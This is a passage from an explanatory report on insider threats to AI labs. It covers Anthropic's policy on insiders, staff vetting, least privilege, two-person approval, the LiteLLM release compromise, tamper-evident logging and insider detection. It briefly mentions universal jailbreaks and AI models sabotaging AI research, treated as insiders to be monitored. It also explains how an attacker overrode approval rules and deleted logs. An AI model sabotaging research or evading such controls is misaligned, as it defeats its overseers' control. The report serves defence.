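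The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. For weapons, Anthropic worries about many people using a model without its safeguards. It considers this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It adds that the few employees who might be able to steal a model do not "significantly affect the risk level". For models that can do AI research, its main concern at that level was sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

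The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because one thief can supply everyone else. If an employee published the weights, anybody with enough computing power could remove the safeguards, and Anthropic could not take the files back, whereas it can usually fix a jailbreak. Few employees are able to steal the weights, which lowers the chance of a theft, but perhaps not by enough. If 100 people could steal the model and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10 percent. Nobody knows the real chance, and Anthropic doesn't offer an estimate.

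Although the standard excludes these insiders, Anthropic's published plans for ASL-3 included a programme to manage insider threats, training for staff and simulated attacks by insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The exclusion means that Anthropic does not claim these measures would stop a sophisticated insider.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, goes further for AI that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate progress in it. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use such AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs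 for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, which it counts as insiders.

Critics have focused on who counts as a sophisticated insider. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Executives and senior technicians at those companies can arrange access to the machines, so on a literal reading they are sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic has not promised to protect its models against them. Some also have a motive, because their companies build competing models.

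An Anthropic employee replied that the phrase was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, but could not explain why the policy was worded differently. On this reading, the threat model includes a data-centre employee who can reach the machines but has no permission to read the weights. The Anthropic employee believed that the company was well protected against such people, but acknowledged that the decision was up to others and that they did not know every detail of how the company had checked its partners.

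That reply settles one objection, but if cloud staff are within the threat model, Anthropic's protections have to work against people who can physically handle the hardware. The critics doubt that they do. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Nitro, the system Amazon uses to separate its customers' data from its own staff. Nitro gives Amazon's administrators no way to log in to a customer's machine, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine that claim. The critics answered that skilled teams with unlimited physical access have often defeated protections of this kind.

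The narrower reading is probably what Anthropic intended, because its stated reason mentions only employees. Having a small number of trustworthy employees doesn't justify leaving out executives at other companies. But the narrower reading also requires more of Anthropic than the Nitro review provides. The review is good evidence of protection against an administrator who tries to log in, weaker evidence of protection against an attacker with tools and several days alone with a server, and no evidence about Google's or Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic could settle the wording by publishing a definition that specifies whether cloud staff are included. The current policy does not contain one.

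The exclusion also complicates comparisons with RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier labs at roughly SL3, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team, who at most labs would presumably be the sort of person Anthropic excludes.

### Vetting and offboarding

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, matched to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. Measures concerning staff begin at the second level.

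| Level | Main measures that it adds for staff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, a set procedure for departures, protected channels for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | Rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays and job rotation, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work on protected insights, living quarters on site |

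The first three levels resemble ordinary practice at a careful company. The fourth would change employees' private lives, and the experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth the loss of productivity and morale. Compulsory holidays can help expose wrongdoing, because an employee who hides something by adjusting records every day can't do so while she is away, and her replacement may notice.

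Vetting should at least confirm that the person interviewed is the person who turns up to work. For a remote employee, that means checking identity documents on a live call, contacting previous employers using contact details the lab found independently, and handing over the laptop in person. These steps would stop many fraudulent workers. Personality tests are much less useful because applicants can hide the traits being tested.

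Even a good check on job applicants produces mostly false alarms, because planted candidates are rare. Suppose that two of every 10,000 applicants are plants, and that a check identifies 90 percent of plants but also flags 2 percent of honest people. It would flag about 200 honest applicants and, on average, fewer than two plants, so more than 99 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further. A lab that rejected everyone flagged would lose many good researchers for every plant it kept out.

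Offboarding is easier to get right because the lab controls most of it. The lab has to close the person's accounts, collect their devices, cancel their tokens and keys, and replace any password they shared with colleagues. TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) warns that closing a corporate login can leave developer tokens working. CrowdSec made a simpler mistake by knowingly keeping the account open. If a departing engineer needs another week to finish something, the lab can give her new access to that one project, with an end date, and close everything else.

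Some people who never formally left also keep old permissions, like the developer whose account led the GhostAction attackers to an Uber project. A procedure that starts only when somebody resigns will miss such cases, so a lab also needs to review access when people change teams or hand over a project.

A lab cannot erase what a departing researcher remembers, and California, where several leading labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A lab can ask departing researchers to sign or reaffirm a confidentiality agreement, and should tell them specifically which methods it covers. This helps prevent accidental disclosure but does little to stop someone who intends to sell a secret.

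### Whistleblowers and leakers

An employee who reports wrongdoing differs from one who leaks mainly in who receives the information and how much is disclosed. Both may copy the same document and feel equally strongly about it. Someone reporting wrongdoing gives evidence of a problem to a person entitled to act on it, such as a board member or a regulator, while a leaker gives confidential material to people who are not entitled to have it. US trade-secret law similarly protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law, but not one who posts the same secret online.

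Suppose an engineer discovers that her lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run. If she sends the test records to a director, she is reporting. If she posts them on a forum with the training code attached, she has leaked the code, however good her reasons. Telling a journalist that the test never took place, without revealing anything technical, falls between the two. It may break her contract, but it gives rivals no know-how, so a security team would be wrong to treat this embarrassing but not dangerous disclosure like the theft of weights.

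The boundary can be hard to draw. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher for leaking. He said the document contained nothing sensitive and that he had shared it with outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its weak defences against foreign espionage. OpenAI denied that the memo had led to his dismissal. Either way, a colleague who noticed a security problem that year could reasonably have wondered whether it was safe to mention it.

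Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protected reporting among their security measures at the second level, before they ask for any screening of new hires. Coworkers are often the first to notice that somebody is copying files or has come under pressure, and an employee who has made one mistake under blackmail needs somewhere to admit it. Employees who trust the internal channel also have less reason to take their concerns elsewhere.

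Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between recipients, who include the officer responsible for the policy and at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about that officer, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to protect people who report from retaliation and to update its board on reports every quarter. It also says it will not use contracts to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published revised reporting rules that added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help employees who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone.

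California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, makes some of these protections legally binding. If an employee who works on critical safety risks reports a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate, the developer may not punish them for it. The law might not protect an engineer whose job has nothing to do with such risks, or someone who reports a lesser problem.

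Stricter security can work against these channels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab at the fourth level review what its staff publish and regulate their social media use. Such a review could stop a researcher from accidentally giving away a training method, but it could also let managers suppress criticism. A lab that adopts it should state in writing that reports to directors, regulators and lawyers need no approval, and should let someone other than the manager being criticized decide what counts as secret.

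## Least privilege and two-person approval

A lab can limit in advance what any one account can do, even though it can't predict which researcher someone will blackmail or whose laptop will install a malicious package. These limits work whether a dishonest employee or a thief is using the account.

### Principles that are easy to confuse

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975. For example, a training job needs to read its own dataset and write checkpoints, so under least privilege it can't read other teams' data, delete old checkpoints or publish anything.

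Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who writes a change to the training code can't also approve it and release the result. A lab can follow least privilege and still lack this protection. If one engineer's job is to write, approve and release code, she needs all three permissions and can hold them under least privilege.

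Need-to-know restricts information, so even a fully trusted senior researcher doesn't see the design of a new architecture unless her work requires it. This includes information shared in conversation, which file permissions can't control. Least privilege also restricts actions that reveal nothing, such as deleting a file or starting a job.

A compartment is a set of information or systems with its own list of members. Membership of one gives no access to another, even for senior staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had developed its o1 reasoning model inside a compartment that staff called a tent. Staff had to check that a colleague was also in the tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. With compartments, a lab doesn't have to decide who can access each document, but access is less tightly limited than under least privilege, since each member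 can usually see most of what is inside.

Two-person approval requires two people to consent to a sensitive action. It is a form of separation of duties, but the two people may have the same job and permissions. The software that enforces the rule usually checks for approval from two accounts and can't verify that different people are using them.

### Roles, attributes, time limits and narrow tokens

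In role-based access control, the lab gives each role a set of permissions and each person one or more roles. On a training cluster, a "pretraining engineer" might be able to start jobs and read the pretraining data, while a "release manager" can publish models but can't start jobs. An auditor can read a short list of roles and see who can do what. But roles tend to accumulate permissions. If one engineer needs another team's dataset for an afternoon, the quickest solution is to add access to her role, which also gives it to the forty colleagues who share that role. The access often stays in place because nobody remembers to remove it.

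Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed list with a rule about the person, the resource and the circumstances. A lab could let a job load a checkpoint only if both belong to the same project, the job's container came from the approved pipeline, and the cluster has no connection to the open internet. An engineer who can load the checkpoint through such a job would be refused on her laptop, even though her role is the same. The rule relies on accurate labels, so if somebody files a checkpoint under the wrong project, the wrong people can read it. It is also harder to determine who can read a particular file, because the answer depends on where they are and what they are running.

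Just-in-time access means people have no standing permission and request it when they need it. If a training run crashes overnight, the engineer on duty asks to read its checkpoints for two hours and gives a reason. A colleague approves the request, and the permission expires after two hours. An engineer who needs this once a week has access for 2 of 168 hours, so a thief who stole her account at a random moment would have no access about 99 percent of the time. A patient thief could wait for the next crash or file a request in her name, so the colleague has to know whether the run really crashed.

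A narrowly scoped token grants only some of its owner's permissions. Someone who owns every repository in an organisation can create a token that expires in an hour and can only be used to propose changes to one repository. Similarly, a release job needs a token that can upload one package, but it doesn't need permission to edit code or read secrets.

Expiry dates on credentials work even when people forget to replace them. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a breach in October 2026 at Zeabur, a small company that hosts other firms' applications. Attackers used Zeabur's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million records of customers' settings, the kind of record where customers keep passwords and keys. Zeabur's administrator tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. The company had replaced credentials after an earlier breach in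 August but missed these.

### Who can read the weights

RAND (2024) advises labs to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored, access-controlled systems, and to reduce the number of people with access to them. Each extra copy has to be defended, and anyone with access could steal the weights or have their access stolen. If each person carries the one-in-a-thousand yearly risk assumed earlier, cutting their number from 100 to ten would lower the yearly chance of a theft from almost 10 percent to about 1 percent. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the remaining ten.

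The advice rests mainly on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and notes that not all of them supported every recommendation. Actual leaks provide some evidence too. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, and cites models from Meta and Mistral. Both companies had let the files leave their own systems. Meta had sent its model to approved outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

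OpenAI described its controls in June 2024, days after RAND's study appeared, so it was more likely describing existing practice than responding to the study. An internal service sends each access request to the people authorised to decide it. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one person and expires unless somebody renews it. The service also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to employees who would otherwise request a broad one. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its weights requires authorisation from two people, as part of the ASL-3 protections.

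These are the right kinds of control, but neither company said how many people can gain access under them or how many systems hold weights. Two-person approval is a much stronger limit when a dozen people can request access than when a thousand can. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how far either company has followed RAND's advice.

### LiteLLM's October 2026 incident

After the malicious March releases, LiteLLM moved testing and releasing into separate repositories and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. An intruder in the main code repository would therefore not have had access to the repository that published packages. The October attacker got around this separation by using an account with authority over both.

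The attack began with a mistake on 27 May 2026, when somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository, according to Jensen and Wang in the company's root-cause report. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's installation of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that ran coding agents and let them propose code changes. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform.

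The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. Somebody had given it one from the organisation owner's account, with full permissions, so the attacker now controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before an owner changes sensitive settings, but not here, because this kind of token counts as having already passed that check.

That night the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of two internal repositories, within about a minute of each other, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The workflows collected whatever secrets the pipeline could reach, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges. After March, Dholakia and Jaff had reported deleting roughly 6,000 old branches to reduce this sort of abuse, but that could not stop someone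 who could create new branches.

Eleven days later, on 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm". Few people could approve changes to that repository, and the attacker could not get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restriction and pushed the change.

The one remaining barrier was release approval. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account that works only from one physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to release more often, allowing any engineer to approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California).

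Martin reports that Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they gave access to.

### Where each control would have held

| Attacker's step | Control that would have held | What it would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the agent platform with the leaked key | Revoking the key in May, or giving it an expiry date | The whole attack by this route |
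| Takes the owner's token from the platform | A token that can only propose changes to chosen repositories | Control of the organisation, though not misleading pull requests |
| Steals two engineers' tokens from the pipeline | Short-lived pipeline tokens that belong to no person | Approving the release as two different engineers |
| Redirects the release repository | Restricted approval that an owner can't override alone | The switch to malicious source code |
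| Starts and approves the release | The locked device, under a rule that an owner can't change alone | Publication |

Revoking the key would have been the easiest of these by far, but it depended on somebody finishing a task. A narrow token would have protected LiteLLM even after the task was forgotten. GitHub separates permission to edit workflow files from permission to edit other code, and an agent that fixes bugs rarely needs both. Without the workflow permission, the attacker could not have added the workflows that stole the engineers' tokens. The attacker might still have edited a script that an existing workflow runs, so the pipeline's own secrets needed limits too.

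Jensen and Wang write that restricted approval kept the attacker from getting the change merged until the owner's token was used to remove the restriction. LiteLLM had put the release process in a separate compartment, but this gave little protection while one account administered both sides.

Jensen and Wang also argue that the relaxed release rule was not decisive, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. They think the attacker used separate tokens to avoid conspicuous entries in the access log. They are probably right. The attacker overrode the release repository's protections between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, according to The Hacker News, and LiteLLM did not learn of the malicious release until shortly before 13:00. One more changed setting before dawn would probably have gone unnoticed too. The relaxed rule made the attack easier and less conspicuous,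 but restoring it would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The underlying weakness was that one account could change the rules meant to restrain it. A lab can require a second person to approve any change to an approval rule, even one made by an owner. It can also enforce approval in a separate system. npm's staged publishing does this, so a stolen GitHub token gives an attacker no authority at the registry.

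### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one that it was sure the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached. This was the right response because the company could not be certain it had traced every stolen token, but it was a far larger job than revoking the master key in May would have been.

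LiteLLM's switch to keyless signing in November leaves one fewer permanent secret to steal. The October attacker did not need to steal the signing key, however, because the real pipeline signed the malicious release. LiteLLM also moved regular releases from Saturday to Tuesday morning, when more staff are at work to notice a bad release, and started a one-month trial of a long-term-support version, which users can stay on for longer (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). The attacker, however, published on a Wednesday, during the night in California.

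LiteLLM also opened a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public sees them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed LiteLLM's code in a programme run with OpenAI. Both steps concern flaws in LiteLLM's product, but the October attack did not depend on such a flaw. Of all these changes, revoking the tokens addresses the cause most directly, but it will stay effective only if the replacement tokens have narrower permissions and expire.

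### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose 20 engineers can start or approve a release, and each has a 2 percent chance of having a token stolen in a given year. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the choice of approver matters.

If the thefts are independent, the chance that no engineer loses a token is 0.98²⁰, or about 66.8 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 27.2 percent. That leaves a 6.0 percent chance that at least two engineers lose tokens, and two tokens are enough to satisfy a rule that any two engineers may release. The chance for a particular pair is only 0.04 percent, but 20 engineers make 190 pairs, any of which the thief can use. The calculation slightly overstates the danger, because two unrelated thieves with one token each would have to find each other.

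Now suppose that a release needs approval from any one engineer and from a separate locked device, which has a 0.1 percent chance of compromise. At least one engineer loses a token in 33.2 percent of years, so the chance that a thief gets both approvals is 0.1 percent of that, or about 0.03 percent. The device rule is therefore about 180 times safer than the any-two rule, although both require two approvals. Most of the difference arises because the thief can't choose where the second approval comes from.

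A lab without such a device can still benefit a good deal by naming two lead engineers and requiring at least one of the two approvers to be a lead. The table compares all three rules. Its last column adds a 1 percent chance of a theft like LiteLLM's, in which the thief uses one token to get the others and can also change the approval rule.

| Who has to consent | 20 engineers | 200 engineers | 20 engineers, plus a 1% chance of a LiteLLM-style theft |
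|---|---|---|---|
| Any two engineers | 6.0% | 91% | 6.9% |
| One of two named leads, plus any other engineer | 1.2% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Any engineer, plus the locked device | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The any-two rule becomes much less secure as a lab grows. At a lab with 200 engineers, a thief could expect to satisfy it in nine years out of ten. If thefts are independent, the chance of satisfying the device rule can't exceed 0.1 percent, however many engineers the lab hires.

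The token thefts at LiteLLM were not independent. If they had been, someone who had stolen one engineer's token would have had about a 32 percent chance of finding that at least one of the other 19 engineers had also lost one. The attacker started with the owner's token, which could run code in the pipeline, and took two more tokens stored there the same day. That single theft was enough to get through both approvals, which LiteLLM had counted as separate barriers.

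A 1 percent chance of such a theft adds little to the risk under the any-two rule, which was already weak, but it makes the risk under the device rule about 30 times higher. If no single account can change the device rule, that risk falls back to about 0.03 percent, because a thief with every engineer's token would still need the device. A lab should therefore check which accounts can switch off the device requirement before it buys better devices.

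### Approvers who click without reading

An engineer who receives thirty approval requests a day won't study all of them. In September 2022, a hacker with an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one. There is little reason to expect someone approving a colleague's routine release to be more careful than the contractor was with their own account.

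The LiteLLM attacker seems to have counted on careless reading. The malicious repository's name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, which a tired reviewer could easily have missed. A program that compares the name with a list of permitted sources would catch the difference every time. Labs should use software for exact comparisons and ask people the questions it can't answer, such as whether anyone planned this release or why a colleague needs the weights on a Sunday.

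An unread approval helps a malicious insider more than a thief with one stolen account. The thief still has to steal a second account or trick another person into approving the request, and that person may mention it to the engineer who supposedly made it. The insider's colleagues know her and expect her requests. If they approve them without reading them, two-person approval gives almost no protection against her beyond recording a second name in the log.

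In the LiteLLM release, nobody approved the change to the release repository, and the attacker supplied both approvals for the release itself, so more attentive reviewers would have made no difference at that point. Requiring the approver to touch a physical security key each time would have helped, because a copied token can't substitute for a person being present.

A lab can also check whether its approvers read the requests they receive. It can occasionally send them harmless requests that they ought to refuse, such as a request for model weights from someone on an unrelated project, and count how many they approve. If they approve nine out of ten, the lab should reduce the number of requests they have to review before it adds another approver.

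### How much this slows research

Approval rules slow work down, and companies under pressure will try to avoid the delay. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule because it got in the way of frequent releases. Suppose 500 researchers each need approval twice a week and wait 15 minutes each time. The lab loses up to 250 hours a week, the working time of about six people. If it requires approval only for reading weights, changing the release process and a few other dangerous actions, there might be 20 requests a week and five hours of waiting.

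Waiting for approval is also less disruptive if people can do something else in the meantime. Google requires a second engineer to review nearly every code change, and its researchers reported in 2018 that the median time for the entire review was less than four hours. Engineers work on other changes while they wait. A researcher whose training run has crashed can't always do that, because an expensive cluster may stand idle until someone approves her access to the checkpoints. A lab needs an approver on duty at all hours for such cases.

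Restricting access to weights disrupts fairly little work, since most staff can use the models through an interface. Compartmentalizing algorithmic insights is more disruptive, because many more people need them to do their jobs. If a compartment keeps one team from learning that another has already solved its problem, nobody files a request or records a delay, and the lab may never find out what it lost. It makes sense to reserve compartments for the few insights that would help a rival most and accept that the rest will circulate among staff.

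Least privilege can also slow down the response to an attack. PyPI's copy of the malicious LiteLLM release was frozen by 13:23 UTC, but the container images stayed available until 14:20. Jensen and Wang explain that the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. A lab can avoid this by letting many more people withdraw a release than publish one. Somebody could misuse that power to cause an outage, but the lab can restore a withdrawn release, whereas it can't recover credentials that malware has stolen.

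When a rule slows work too much, there are usually better options than dropping it. LiteLLM could have kept its locked device and set up a second one, so that two people in different places could approve releases. By the figures above, a second device would have raised the yearly risk from 0.03 to about 0.07 percent, provided that no single account could change the rule. Letting any two engineers approve releases raised it to 6.0 percent.

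## Access logs and the detection of misuse

An approval rule does little to stop someone who misuses legitimate access, and the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October used stolen tokens to override one rule and satisfy another. A lab also needs to notice misuse and work out afterwards what happened, and it relies on access logs for both.

### Logging, monitoring, alerting and prevention

Suppose an employee starts copying a model checkpoint to a personal drive at two in the morning. Logging means the storage server records the copying. Monitoring means a person or a program checks these records for signs of misuse. Alerting means telling a particular person in time to act, and prevention means the server blocks the copy.

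An organization can record suspicious activity without detecting it. TanStack, for example, had records of its two unusual release runs but no alert on them. Prevention works well for model weights, but it is much harder to write a rule that blocks every misuse of a design document without also blocking the engineers who need to read it. For such documents, a lab mostly has to allow access and monitor what people do.

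### What a useful log entry holds

An entry that reads "jlee, read, checkpoint store, success" is nearly useless to an investigator. A better one has most of the following details.

| Detail | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC, from a clock that all systems share | Whether this happened before or after another event |
| Person and account | J. Lee, through a service account | Who started a job that ran under a shared identity |
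| Device and credential | Laptop 4471, token number 8812 | Whether someone used her token on another machine |
| Object and amount | 3 terabytes of checkpoint 88 | Whether she looked at a file or copied all of it |
| Destination | The evaluation cluster | Whether the data left the lab |
| Result and authority | Allowed, under a request that M. Chen approved | Whether anyone had agreed to it |

The device and destination recorded in a log entry matter most when someone has stolen a valid token. In the earlier example of the engineer who updated a charting package, these details could have shown that her token was suddenly in use on an unfamiliar machine. Refused requests should also be logged, because someone testing what they can reach will usually be refused a few times first. Each entry should contain the token's identifying number, not the token itself.

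### Protecting logs from the people they record

Administrators usually control everything on a machine, including its logs, so a dishonest administrator can erase evidence of misuse. Separate custody means each system immediately sends its log entries to a second system, which different people run under different accounts. An intruder who takes over the first system can stop it from sending new entries, but the lab can set an alert for when entries stop arriving.

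The second system can keep the logs in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. The restriction also applies to the people who manage the logs, since they are insiders too.

Hash chaining makes tampering visible. The logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it. The table uses a toy hash, simple enough to check by hand, that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of files copied, and keeps the last three digits. The last column shows the hashes if Ben changes his logged count from 400 files to 4.

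| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash after Ben's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana copies 12 files | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 2. Ben copies 400 files | 12 × 7 + 400 = 484 | 484 | 088 |
| 3. Chloe copies 3 files | 484 × 7 + 3 = 3,391 | 391 | 619 |

Ben's change alters his own hash and every later one. With the toy hash, he could hide the change by altering Chloe's 3 files to 775, which brings the last hash back to 391. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which cover every character of an entry and make it practically impossible to find a different entry with the same hash.

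If Ben controls the whole log, though, he can recompute every hash after his change. He can also delete entries from the end, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. The lab therefore has to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to someone Ben can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor has noted "three entries, 391", Ben can no longer alter those three entries without the change being detectable. A chain doesn't help with events that no system recorded or entries that were false from the start.

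The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October deleted records twice, according to a timeline in The Hacker News. On 10 October, the attacker deleted two workflow runs minutes after using them to steal engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the attacker deleted the records of the production and staging runs about 13 minutes after the malicious version reached PyPI. The owner's stolen token gave the attacker control of both the pipeline and its run records.

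GitHub also keeps an audit log, which an organisation's owners can read but not edit. Despite the missing run records, LiteLLM published a full account within two days, although it acknowledges that some of its first day's updates were wrong. It is unclear how far the missing records caused these errors. An alert when the run records were deleted on 10 October would have given LiteLLM more than ten days to find the intruder before the malicious release. Such an alert would seldom be false, because engineers rarely have a reason to delete the record of a run minutes after it ends.

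### When credentials end up in the logs

LiteLLM had a different problem in March 2026, when its logs exposed API keys. Its customers can add guardrails, which are filters that check requests to an AI model. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM logged all of it, including the headers that contained API keys. The keys appeared as plain text in spending logs, which some administrators could read, and in performance traces, which anyone with access to the tracing system could read.

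Requests kept working normally, so customers saw no symptoms. LiteLLM dated the incident to 18 March and said its duration was unknown. A customer with such a guardrail therefore couldn't know which days' logs to search, and the safe course was to replace every key that had passed through it.

The bug undermined access control, because an engineer who could only read performance traces could pick up a key to a model she had no permission to use. It also undermined the logs as evidence, because if she used that key, the access log would show the key's rightful owner as the user.

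Append-only storage makes it worse to log a key by mistake, since nobody can delete the entry. It is better to remove secrets before writing the entry, but the code that removes them needs testing like any other. In August 2026 LiteLLM began to pass its records of failed model calls through an existing function that masks credentials. Because of how the function copied those records, they roughly doubled in size with every retry. In September a process at one customer grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and the customer's platform went down.

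### Data-loss prevention and behavioural analytics

Data-loss prevention software inspects data leaving a company's devices or network, and records the transfer, prompts the user about it or blocks it. Some rules check the contents for signs such as a "confidential" label, text in the format of an API key or a passage from a known document. Others check only the destination or the amount of data.

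Rules that limit how much data can leave a server suit model weights. If the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 300 days to copy three terabytes. These rules don't protect algorithmic insights, which can fit in a small file. Rules that check the contents of outgoing data can catch a careless employee who attaches the wrong file to an email, but someone who retypes, encrypts or photographs the document can usually get past them.

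Behavioural analytics compares what people do with what they, or colleagues in similar jobs, usually do. An engineer who normally opens 30 documents a day but opens 900 on a Sunday would get a high anomaly score. The method can catch a thief who does only what the lab permits, but it has trouble detecting one who works slowly. It can also flag honest people who change projects, because their behaviour changes too.

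The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against a Google engineer describes two ways the company monitored employees. Google logged their transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and it combined door records with login records to look for risks. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, Google's security team received an "Impossible Location Signal".

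### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing from it. Once a month it runs a detector that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest people. On average, each run will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 thieves and 4,998 × 0.01, or about 50, honest people, so only about 3.5 percent of the alarms are real. Screening job applicants has the same problem.

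The detector is still useful. Before the alarm, the chance that a given employee was a thief was 0.04 percent, and the alarm makes it 87 times higher. That justifies an hour of quiet checking but is nowhere near enough for an accusation. The numbers also depend on how often the lab runs the detector. If the lab ran it every working day with the same error rate, it would produce about 12,500 false alarms a year, or two and a half for each honest employee.

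An organization could add a second signal with the same accuracy and investigate only people who trigger both. This would cut false alarms a hundredfold if the signals are independent, meaning that an honest person who triggers one is no more likely than other honest people to trigger the other.

| Whom the lab investigates | Thieves flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
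|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who triggers the first signal | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Anyone who triggers both, if independent | 1.6 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Anyone who triggers both, if 30% of honest people who trigger the first also trigger the second | 1.6 | 15 | 10% |
| Anyone who triggers either, if independent | 2.0 | 99 | 2% |

However, the chance of missing a thief rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. The third row is closer to what a lab should expect from two programs that read the same logs. An engineer working towards a deadline may both log in at midnight and download more than usual, so the second program will sometimes repeat the first one's false alarm. A colleague's report or a bank's warning about a payment would be a better second signal, because it comes from outside the logs.

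### How detectors perform outside the arithmetic

The 90 percent and 1 percent figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find because companies seldom publish their logs or their insider cases. Most researchers therefore test detectors on synthetic data. The best-known collection comes from Carnegie Mellon University. One version simulates 4,000 employees over about 17 months, with five culprits whose actions experts scripted. In a 2017 paper on deep learning for insider-threat detection, Aaron Tuor and colleagues reported that their best model ranked the culprits' activity, on average, above 95.5 percent of everything else. In a list of 4,000 people, about 180 would still rank above the culprit.

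Synthetic data probably makes a detector look better than it is. The people who made the data decided what normal work looks like, and real offices are messier. The detector is also tested only on culprits whom somebody imagined. Claims of high accuracy mean particularly little here, because with five culprits among 4,000 people, a program that never flags anyone is correct for 99.9 percent of them.

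*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013) describes a stronger test that used real activity. Ted Senator and colleagues monitored about 5,500 users at one company, while a separate team inserted traces of invented insiders. The researchers scored each user's activity one day at a time. At the system's best, its top 50 user-days included 65 times as many malicious ones as a random selection would. Even with that improvement, only 2.6 percent of alarms would be real at a lab with 2 thieves among 5,000 people. The test also relied on scripted culprits, and if the company had an undetected real thief, the researchers would have counted a correct alarm about that person as false.

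On this evidence, detectors can shorten the list of people to examine, but identifying a thief takes further investigation. The case of Linwei Ding, the defendant in the indictment, is a test of detection with a real thief.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its AI processors run efficiently, and his job gave him access to confidential designs. He uploaded them to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until the following spring. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of these as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

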